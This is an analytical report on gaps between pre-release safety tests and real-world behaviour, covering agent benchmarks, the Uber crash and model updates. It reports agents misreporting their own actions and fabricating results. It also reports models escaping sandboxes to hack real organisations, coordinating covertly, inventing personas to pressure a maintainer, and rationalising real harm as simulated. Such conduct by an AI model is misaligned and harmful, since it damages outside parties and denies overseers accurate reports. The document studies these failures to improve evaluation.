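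Each institute built its own version of the tools and ran every task ten times with each model. A fourth model played the user and graded the whole record of each run against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, some about correctness and others about safety. People who checked a sample agreed with its grading on 99% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 96% in Korea's.

No model was fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks. Of the 703 runs that finished within the limits, 189 (27%) met every criterion. This share ranged from 15% to 58% across combinations of model, task set and institute. Yet in every combination, the agents met at least 74% of the correctness criteria and at least 80% of the safety criteria. Small lapses add up over a long task. If an agent meets each of ten criteria 90% of the time, independently, it meets all ten in only 35% of runs.

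Agents that completed a task correctly did not always complete it safely. In one task, a customer whose laptop was late demanded details about the supplier that the agent wasn't allowed to share. In Singapore's version, two of the models completed every run correctly, but both had a safety failure in every run.

Some agents also gave false accounts of what they had done. One noted that it must not tell a customer about internal risk flags, told the customer about them, and then reported that it hadn't. Another claimed to see a payment confirmation that never appeared, and added the unconfirmed flights to a calendar. An evaluator who read only the final messages would have passed both runs.

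On the six tasks Singapore designed, one model was fully correct and safe in 58% of runs in Singapore's version of the test and 35% in Korea's. The results differed even though the institutes had tried to align the two versions, so a customer with different tools could easily get another result. Agents rarely said they were in a simulation, and only in the flight-booking task. One agent that couldn't open the booking site decided this was a "demo/test environment" and made up a reservation.

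An incompetent agent can also look safe. In Korea's runs of its own tasks, one model never got far enough for 19% of the safety criteria to apply. The institutes left those criteria out of its safety score, so the score covered fewer chances to fail. In one run, the grading model gave an agent credit for protecting sensitive data that the agent had never opened, and the human checker disagreed.

The 27% figure shows that Baek and colleagues had good reason to score correctness and safety separately. It isn't an estimate of how often office agents work safely, because the institutes chose tasks in which an agent could leak secrets.

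### Asking a model what it would do

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do, or which action is right, without letting it act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers are a poor guide to how an agent based on the same model would behave.

In one example, a prompt tells a model that its company will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training, and that it could secretly copy itself. The prompt then asks whether it would. An agent would have to infer the same situation from an email about a new release, found among lunch plans and a fire-safety policy. Nobody would list its options or point out the moral question. It would act through a series of small commands, many harmless on their own, and adjust to the results. The scaffold would also give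 it memory and prompt it to plan, so it might reason differently from a model answering the question directly.

Tests of models need evidence that their results match how the models behave, just as psychologists trust a questionnaire about extraversion only if people who score high on it also behave like extraverts. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite several studies in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out as agents. Cartagena and Teixeira describe one in which a web-browsing agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people had reworded the prompts, although the model refused the same requests in chat. *Mind the GAP* fits this pattern but doesn't test it directly, because it compares the words and actions of the same agent in the same run.

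Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary, and questionnaires still have some use. A model that says it would copy itself gives its developer a reason to investigate, though a reassuring answer is much weaker evidence of what the model would do.

Critics also call many agent tests contrived, because the scenarios may put the model under extreme pressure or give it conflicting goals. One reply is that real use includes stranger configurations than any test. Programmers leave coding agents running overnight in a loop that repeats the same prompt until the task is done. Some write threatening instructions in capital letters. Software faults can trap a model in repetitive reasoning while it still has access to its tools.

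Real use is strange too, which is a good reason not to dismiss a test just because it looks strange. But real use is strange in other ways, so this doesn't make a contrived test representative. An evaluator would still need to know which configurations people use and how common each one is, because results can differ greatly between them. In Cartagena and Teixeira's study, a few sentences of instructions changed GPT-5.2's rate of forbidden attempts from 27% to 84%. A developer can't try every combination, because customers write their own instructions and often build their own scaffolds.

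### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models could install software through an intermediary program. They found a previously unknown flaw in that program, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the benchmark's answers.

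The agents carried out about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face over two and a half days, The Decoder reports. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's internal systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated through an unauthorised shared message board. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its models were behind the attack, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

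OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models didn't have to break out of the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left it connected to the internet. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

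The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but nobody at either company noticed until late July. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed either. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, so for about three months it appeared to have had no incidents. The July count may have been incomplete, since Anthropic's next report covered four incidents (Paganini, 2026, *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*).

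The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) connected its test to the internet so that agents could download the tools they needed. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs on two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance.

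None of the three environments kept the agents away from real consequences, but the reasons differed:

- OpenAI had isolated its models, but behind a program with a flaw that nobody knew about.
- Anthropic had assumed that its models were isolated without checking. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company accepts that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.
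- AISI had assumed that models would not turn an open connection on real people. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as they improved.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the sandbox's isolation before every evaluation. It also wants them to have the model try to find a way out of the sandbox, under close supervision, before the real runs begin.

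### Real targets taken for simulated ones

The three Claude models in Anthropic's July report reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but carried on each time. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public website, and 15 real computers ran it. Early on, the model reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks said it was 2026. An unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

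The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three incidents in which each model faced a different task and saw different evidence.

Like chatbots that help with harmful requests because they conclude that nothing real will happen, some of these models did things that would have been acceptable only in a test. Outside testing, an agent with no reliable information about the date might make the same mistake and take a real customer's system for a mock-up, much as the flight-booking agent took its failed connection to mean that it could invent a reservation.

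False beliefs explain only part of the agents' behaviour. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By September, it had identified two alignment problems: a tendency to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The September account fits the evidence better. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions in AISI's test, where the internet access was intentional. AISI says the evidence is mixed on how far its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

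Tasks that seemed impossible probably contributed. In two of Anthropic's incidents, the model looked elsewhere after it failed to reach its simulated target. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. But AISI saw similar behaviour from agents that had everything they needed for the intended solution. Agents also encounter tasks they can't complete in ordinary work, so the behaviour is still relevant to deployment even when a faulty task prompted it.

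### What the counts leave open

Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 is about 4 in 100,000, while AISI's 10 in 122 is about 8 in 100, roughly 1,900 times as high. The rates are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's total covers every run it found in which Claude could have obtained internet access, across many kinds of test, while AISI's covers a single exercise with the connection open throughout.

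Even AISI's figure is an average over very different models. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, or 21% of the 43 in which AISI tested it. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other, or 3% of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models accounted for none in 44. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

None of these is a rate for public use. The evaluators had switched off or reduced the safeguards against hacking to measure the most the models could do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what its models did, and AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. But evaluators can't calculate a public rate by adjusting only for the safeguards, because customers also give agents different tasks, tools and instructions.

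To reproduce the behaviour safely, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then put it in simulated scenarios based partly on the OpenAI and AISI incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems. Anthropic reports that several publicly available Claude models did not behave as badly in the same scenarios. That is mildly reassuring, but another model generated all the tools' responses, and nobody has shown that good behaviour in such a simulation predicts good behaviour on live systems.

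In October 2026, Anthropic reported further cases that are harder to attribute to hacking tests. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, both in tests and in the company's internal use. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic considered these cases less serious than the earlier incidents.

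They may still be more informative about ordinary use. Sending a false tip takes no hacking skill, so a filter designed to stop cyberattacks would probably let it through. Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders, but customers' agents still use the live web. Anthropic will now have to predict how those agents behave by testing on copies of the web.

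## How a real margin shrinks after release

Even an accurate test describes a system only as it was on the day of the test. Malware detectors lose accuracy as criminals write new malware, and robotaxis meet unfamiliar streets when a company expands to another city. A safety margin can also shrink because operators change the system, usually for sensible reasons and often without noticing that they have made it less safe.

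### Drift towards the limit

The best-known account of this process comes from Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk. His *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The company goes broke past the first, the workload becomes unacceptable past the second, and the work becomes unsafe past the third. Staff constantly try small variations in how they work. Managers favour the cheaper ones and workers favour the easier ones, so the work gradually moves away from the first two boundaries and towards the third, even if nobody decides to take a bigger risk.

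A shrinking margin is hard to see in a system with several safeguards, because breaching one usually has no visible effect. Suppose a dangerous situation arises ten times a year, and three independent safeguards each miss one in ten. All three fail together about once a century. If a manager drops one safeguard to save money, the expected rate rises to one accident every ten years. But the next year still has a 90% chance of passing without an accident, and the manager may well conclude that the safeguard was unnecessary. If someone in another department then drops a second, the expected rate rises to one accident a year.

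Rasmussen found this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, lorries routinely carried excess loads, the ship took too many passengers, and managers put the crew under time pressure. Different departments and companies made these decisions, and they couldn't see how little margin the others had left.

Rasmussen's evidence comes largely from accidents, so it leaves out organisations that took the same shortcuts without coming to harm, or that noticed the drift and reversed it. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a simulation that reproduces the drift. This shows that his explanation is internally consistent, but not how often real organisations behave this way.

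### People who only watch

In many automated systems, one safeguard is a person who steps in when the machine fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this safeguard can weaken even if nobody removes it.

Skills fade without practice. An experienced operator of an industrial plant can move it to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job requires more skill than normal. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but there may be no time to do so in an emergency.

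People monitoring automated systems lose attention faster than they lose skill. Bainbridge cites experiments in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could no longer keep watching a display on which little happened. Better automation gives operators less to see and less practice, so the most reliable systems may need the most operator training. She also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, and that their successors would never acquire the same skills. If so, a trial staffed by the first generation could measure the safety margin accurately at the time but overstate what it would be ten years later.

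In a recent study, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose hospitals introduced AI that points out possible growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the AI. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that covers this study, identified no other direct evidence of lost skill in its search.

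### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was still under development, so the relevant margin was that of the car and its safety driver together. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and a camera in the cabin:

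| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it predicted or did | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or driving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane | Looking down |
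| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually | Steers at 0.02 seconds |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was walking across the road. Its designers hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

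Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The safety driver was supposed to handle real emergencies, but the car gave no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision, and by then it couldn't. The delay probably mattered a great deal. The car had about 22 metres left when the delay began, and it needed about 21 to stop from 43 mph with the hardest braking the road allowed. If it had braked then, even with some lag in the brakes, it would have hit her far more slowly than 39 mph.

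The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Watching a show was also a deliberate breach of company rules, so Bainbridge's limits on attention explain only part of her distraction.

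Other safeguards were missing too. Until autumn 2017, Uber's test cars had carried a second employee, who logged unusual events. After a new tablet made logging simpler, Uber gave that job to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The second employee had also kept watch, and their presence had reminded the driver to pay attention.

The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, but this was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Uber had not fully replaced this protection. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

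Supervisors could have checked drivers' behaviour on the cabin videos but rarely did. The few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at this driver's recordings.

Only part of this was a loss of existing protection. The software had never been able to anticipate people crossing mid-block, and the car's design disabled Volvo's braking, so the cars never had those protections. Uber did remove an existing protection about five months before the crash, when it took the second employee out of the cars. The drivers' attention may also have declined as they got used to the cars, but Uber had no regular record of their attention that could show a change. The company's crash record gave little warning. In the 18 months before the crash, its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving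 themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and kept Volvo's automatic braking on. It also installed cameras that alert drivers who look away for several seconds.

### Whether people use up added protection

The theory of **risk compensation** predicts that adding safeguards will widen a margin less than expected, because people take more risks when they feel protected. Rasmussen expected this too, and doubted that designers could make a system safer just by widening its margin. The economist Sam Peltzman popularized the idea in 1975 by arguing that drivers had offset the benefits of American car-safety standards by driving more aggressively. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article about HIV prevention, notes that later work showed his results to be wrong.

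An experiment with bicycle helmets supports a weaker version of the theory. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, asked volunteers to wear an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets scored significantly higher on laboratory measures of risk taking, even though the researchers had presented the helmet only as a mount and it couldn't protect them from anything in the experiment. This design avoids a common problem in helmet research, where cyclists who choose to wear a helmet may be more careful to begin with. But people may act differently in traffic than they do in a laboratory.

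Injury data point the other way. According to *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, Olivier and Creighton adjusted their estimate of how well helmets protect cyclists for possible risk compensation, and the result barely changed. Both findings could be right, since a helmet might make riders slightly bolder and still prevent far more injuries than the boldness causes. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites one study in which helmets made no difference to riding speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster with them.

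The evidence therefore gives evaluators a reason to check how users behave after getting a new safeguard, though it doesn't justify assuming that users will cancel out its benefit.

### When the product changes around the model

A chatbot or coding agent includes more than a model. The company that runs it also writes standing instructions, decides how long the model reasons before answering, and chooses how much of the conversation the model can see. The company can change any of these after testing, sometimes several times a month.

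Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to its coding agent in spring 2026. The changes made the agent's work worse, though the company reports no harm to anyone.

| Change | In effect | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
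| Old reasoning deleted once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug kept deleting it on every later turn, making the agent forgetful |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | A less wordy new model | Performance fell by 3% on one evaluation |

The purposes of the three changes closely resemble Rasmussen's pressures. Anthropic knew that the first change would reduce intelligence somewhat and judged the trade worthwhile. It didn't anticipate the damage from the other two. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test missed the bug, partly because it affected only sessions that had been left idle. An unrelated change also hid it in most sessions run from the command line. Weeks of internal testing showed no decline from the instruction to be brief, and Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it later ran a broader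 set of evaluations.

Developers who used the models directly, without Claude Code or Anthropic's related products, were unaffected, so someone who retested only the models would have found nothing wrong.

A similar change at Elon Musk's company xAI did affect safety. On 7 July 2025, an update to the code behind its chatbot Grok restored old instructions, including one telling it not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Grok then praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies on the social network X. AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025) reports that it also suggested people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI says it experimented with the instructions and traced the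 behaviour to particular lines, which is fairly good evidence of the cause but comes only from the company. Musk had also announced a separate improvement to Grok a few days earlier, which may have contributed.

Sometimes the developer changes the model but keeps its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The update was one of several major ones since the model's launch a year earlier. It combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including one that rewarded replies users had marked with a thumbs-up.

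The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished.

### Telling shrinkage from a margin that never existed

When a system does badly in use, an evaluator can rerun the original test on the current version and compare the two scores. Both runs use the same cases and environment, so a clear drop must come from the system. If the score hasn't changed, the evaluator also needs to know how the system did in the field soon after release.

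| Original test, rerun now | Record in the field | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than before release | Worse than at first | The system has changed and the margin has shrunk |
| Same as before release | Worse than at first | Conditions of use have changed, or the test misses the change in the system |
| Same as before release | Bad from the start | The margin never existed outside the test |

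An ageing malware detector belongs in the second row. It will still score as well on the original files, because only the malware has changed.

The rerun has to cover the whole product, including its instructions, settings and safeguards. The evaluator should also keep a working copy of the old version. If the original test turns out to be too narrow, as Anthropic's test of the instruction to be brief did, the evaluator can run a broader one on both versions. Without the old version, the evaluator can't tell from a poor score on a new test whether anything has changed.

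Small declines are easy to miss. If the failure rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, an evaluator needs about 2,300 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. With 300 trials of each, the evaluator would expect about three failures from the earlier version and six from the later one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Repeating a test works less well for the people who supervise a system. Uber trained its drivers on a closed course where motorised dummies stepped into the road. A driver sent back there after six months would know that a dummy was coming and would probably watch for it, even if she had become inattentive on ordinary shifts. The test could show whether she was still able to brake or steer in time, but Uber would have had to review its cabin camera recordings to find out whether she still watched the road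 on ordinary shifts.

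## Which features of tests overstated safety, and which understated it

The cases share a few test features, but the evidence for each varies widely. In the table, "measured" means a study compared results with more and less of the feature, sometimes by simulation and not always with harm as the outcome. "Argued" means the evidence is reasoning, a calculation or single incidents. "Absent" means the feature didn't arise or no study examined it.

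| Feature of the test | Robots | Self-driving cars | Malware detectors | Cyber exercises | Chatbots | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Overstates safety* | | | | | | |
| Easier case mix | measured | argued | measured | measured | argued | measured |
| Cleaner environment | measured | argued | measured | argued | measured | argued |
| Human backstop | absent | measured | absent | absent | absent | argued |
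| Opponents that don't adapt | absent | absent | measured | argued | absent | absent |
| Recognisable as a test | absent | absent | measured | argued | measured | argued |
| Too little exposure for rare events | absent | argued | argued | argued | argued | argued |
| Proxy that is easy to count | argued | argued | measured | argued | argued | measured |
| Tested version differs from the released one | argued | argued | absent | absent | argued | measured |
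| *Understates safety* | | | | | | |
| Cases chosen to cause failure | argued | argued | measured | argued | measured | argued |
| Safeguards switched off | absent | measured | argued | measured | absent | measured |
| No defenders | absent | absent | absent | argued | absent | absent |
| Environment unfamiliar to the system | measured | absent | measured | argued | absent | absent |

Only 14 of the 48 entries for overstated safety are measurements, and half of those concern the case mix or the environment. Only the malware study measures both effects on the same scale, and its detector lost more performance from the move to real computers than from the change in malware families.

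Nobody has measured the effect of too little exposure in any of the cases, because an evaluator can't tell how often tests miss an event until it has happened often enough to count. Waymo's software, for example, had its flooded-road fault for about four years before a car ended up in a creek.

Having a person ready to step in during tests overstates safety only if that person won't be there after release. Simulations suggest that about one in five takeovers by safety drivers prevented a collision, and that protection ended when the drivers were removed. Waymo kept its remote assistants after release, though one of them gave a wrong answer that sent a car past a school bus.

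Opponents that don't adapt and tests that can be recognised matter only where someone or something can react to the test, as malware authors, employees and language models can. Recognition can make a test either overstate or understate safety. Some models, for example, comply with harmful requests more often when they think nothing real will happen, which makes them look less safe than they are.

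Making a sandbox more realistic would not fix a grader that measures the wrong thing. GPT-5.2 often refused in its reply after it had already made a forbidden tool call. A grader that read only the final replies would have counted those cases as safe refusals, even in a perfect replica of a hospital's database.

### Where the system learned

A test environment can make a system look worse than it is if the system was trained in a different one. *DREAM* (2026) compares robot policies on a real robot and in a simulated copy of the same scene, with the objects in matching positions. Success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points lower in simulation, except for one weak policy that scored the same in both.

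*SimFoundry* (2026), which builds simulated scenes from smartphone videos, lists 29 pairs of simulated and real success rates. The simulated rate was lower in 16 pairs, higher in 7, and equal in 6. The largest gap was for a dish-stacking policy that succeeded in every trial on the real robot but in only 34% of simulated trials.

Malware detectors had a similar home advantage, doing far better in the kind of environment that their training traces came from.

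The pattern has exceptions. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports that policies scored slightly higher in a simulator trained on data than on real robots. The trials started from situations like those in the simulator's training data, which may have made them easier to simulate accurately.

### Choosing the version with the best score

Two more features are missing from the table because no case isolates them. One is selection. Developers usually test many versions of a system and release the one with the best score. That score is partly luck, so the chosen version will on average do worse on a fresh test, an effect statisticians call the **winner's curse**.

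Suppose a developer tests ten versions on 100 cases each, and every version has a true failure rate of 5%. Test results will vary by chance, and the best version will fail only about 2 cases on average. If the highest tolerable failure rate is 4%, the developer sees a margin of 2 percentage points, but the chosen version will fail about 5% of fresh cases, 1 point over the limit. With 400 cases per version, the best would still appear to fail only about 3.4% of the time.

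When the versions really differ, the one with the best score is probably better than average, so choosing it makes sense even though its score is misleading.

Public rankings of language models have the same problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) picked the leader on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored it again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the two scores differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The paper estimates that leaders' scores on the full benchmarks are between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high, with the largest error on a benchmark of only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the estimated error was 0.9 points, larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025.

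Choosing a model's settings by its score on the same test that researchers report often inflates the score only modestly. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 image and language models to measure this effect. Tuning on the test set raised accuracy by about 0.1 to 2.8 points compared with tuning on separate data. In 35 of 40 comparisons, the increase was smaller than the ordinary variation between training runs. The models' ranking barely changed as long as all of them were tuned the same way. But each search tried only 30 random settings, and a developer who adjusts a system after every result might inflate its score further.

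*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of replies, let a few companies privately test many variants and publish only the best. In the paper's simulations, testing many variants this way could lift a weaker family of models above a stronger one whose developer had submitted a single version.

Reusing the same test for years seems to do less damage than feared. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard benchmark for image recognition, accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, according to Fregonara and colleagues. But *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) found that the models' ranking hardly changed and that the more accurate models lost less. If developers had gradually fitted their models to the old test, the newer, more accurate models should have lost more, so accuracy probably fell because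 the new images were harder.

Training on published questions is another problem, and may be more serious for language models. *NitiBench+* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of Thai legal questions, cites a private test modeled on a public arithmetic one. Several families of models did up to 13% worse on the private test than on the public one.

These tests all measure ability, and chance moves a low failure rate by fewer percentage points. In 500 cases, it typically moves a 20% failure rate by about 1.8 points and a 1% rate by only about 0.4. But 0.4 points is nearly half of 1%, so selection can still use up a narrow safety margin.

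Saul and colleagues' malware rules were chosen because they had raised no false alarms, but they raised some in later months. Selection may also help explain this, as may the number of rules and the arrival of new software.

### One try or many

Tests can also overstate safety by scoring a system on a single try, which hides whether repeating a refused request would eventually work. Suppose two chatbots each refuse 97% of the harmful requests in a test. Chatbot A always gives in to the same 3% of requests, while chatbot B gives in to any request 3% of the time. If the tester makes each request once, both get about the same score. Repeating a request to chatbot A never changes the answer, but someone who puts any of these requests to chatbot B 100 times has a 95% chance of getting help at least once.

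Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 136 groups of four closely related questions. The questions are meant to be easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times. On single answers, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When they had to be right on four tries at each of the four questions in a group, their average fell to 86%.

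If the 16 answers had been independent, single-try accuracy of about 97% would have produced average consistency of about 60%. The models did better because some of their errors were on questions they got wrong every time. Such questions account for roughly half of the lost consistency across the 18 models. The rest comes from questions that a model sometimes gets right, and a single try can easily miss those failures.

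Tests that use only one wording per question can also miss weaknesses. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any wrong answers had them on just one of the four questions. A tester who picked one question at random from such a group would have missed the weakness three times out of four.

Small differences between models also grow when models are scored on consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

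The 86% figure understates how consistent these models are in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Few of the wrong answers would hurt anyone, and about three-quarters came from misreading pictures. Four people who answered one question from each group were right 91% of the time, but nobody tested whether they would give the same answers again.

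Consistency is improving, at least on these questions. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the score for getting all 16 answers right rose from 50% to 74%. However, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026) reports only small gains in agents' reliability over 24 months of model development.

Of these cases, the phishing trial comes closest to a repeated test. Far more employees clicked at least once over eight months than in the first month alone, but the emails changed from month to month, so the increase reflects differences between the emails as well as repeated tries.

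### Features that understate safety

Testers usually choose these features deliberately, to find faults quickly or to measure the most a system could do, so they are more likely to warn readers about these choices than about a flaw they haven't noticed.

The resulting errors can still be very large. OpenAI's harassment prompts produced a failure rate more than 300 times the rate in actual use, and the hospital's phishing trial bypassed an email filter that could stop nearly all of the messages. Nobody has measured how often defenders would shut out AI attackers on cyber ranges, so the effect of adding defenders can still only be calculated.

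Such features don't always make a test cautious. Prompts that fooled earlier models can stop working on newer ones, and OpenAI's extremism prompts missed a large rise in the real rate for this reason. Switching off safeguards is also dangerous if the test isn't isolated from the outside world. Uber's test car drove on public roads with Volvo's emergency braking switched off, and that system would probably have prevented the fatal crash. In 2026, AI models being tested with reduced safeguards reached real organisations' systems.

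Evaluators also cannot assume that a harsh feature of a test cancels out a lenient one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 replies in use. A test with difficult prompts multiplies that rate by 10, but the model often recognises the test, which divides the rate by 5. The measured rate is therefore 2 per 1,000. If the next model recognises the test more often, and this divides the rate by 20, the measured rate will be 0.5 per 1,000. The new model will look four times as safe even if it still misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 replies in use.

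### Whether systems are usually less safe than their tests imply

Most of these cases include some gap between test and field results, but most systems may not have one, because people report gaps more readily than agreement. Suppose 20 of 100 systems do much worse in the field than in tests, and researchers publish half of those cases but only one in 20 of the others. Readers will see 10 gaps and 4 agreements, so gaps will make up 71% of the published cases even though only 20% of the systems have one.

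Forecasts that researchers commit to before seeing the results are less exposed to this bias. The largest errors in Williams and colleagues' forecasts all made GPT-5.4 look safer than it was. This supports the general claim only weakly, because the forecasts used the same flawed simulation software and most were fairly close.

Simulator developers have reasons to report that simulated results match real ones, and in two comparisons a simulator did better when its own developers tested it. The SIMPLER paper reports much higher correlations between simulated and real results than *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, which compares existing simulators and doesn't introduce one. *PolaRiS* reports a correlation of at least 0.81 in each of its six scenes. *SimFoundry*, which introduces another simulator, reports correlations from −0.40 to 0.82 for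 PolaRiS and from 0.81 to nearly 1 for its own simulator. The tasks and policies differed between studies, so this doesn't prove that anyone chose favourable tests.

Some gaps never become public. Waymo tried to keep the number of stoppages during San Francisco's power cut secret, and Anthropic didn't notice its models' break-ins for about three months. The published cases may therefore leave out some of the worst gaps, even if they overstate how often gaps occur.

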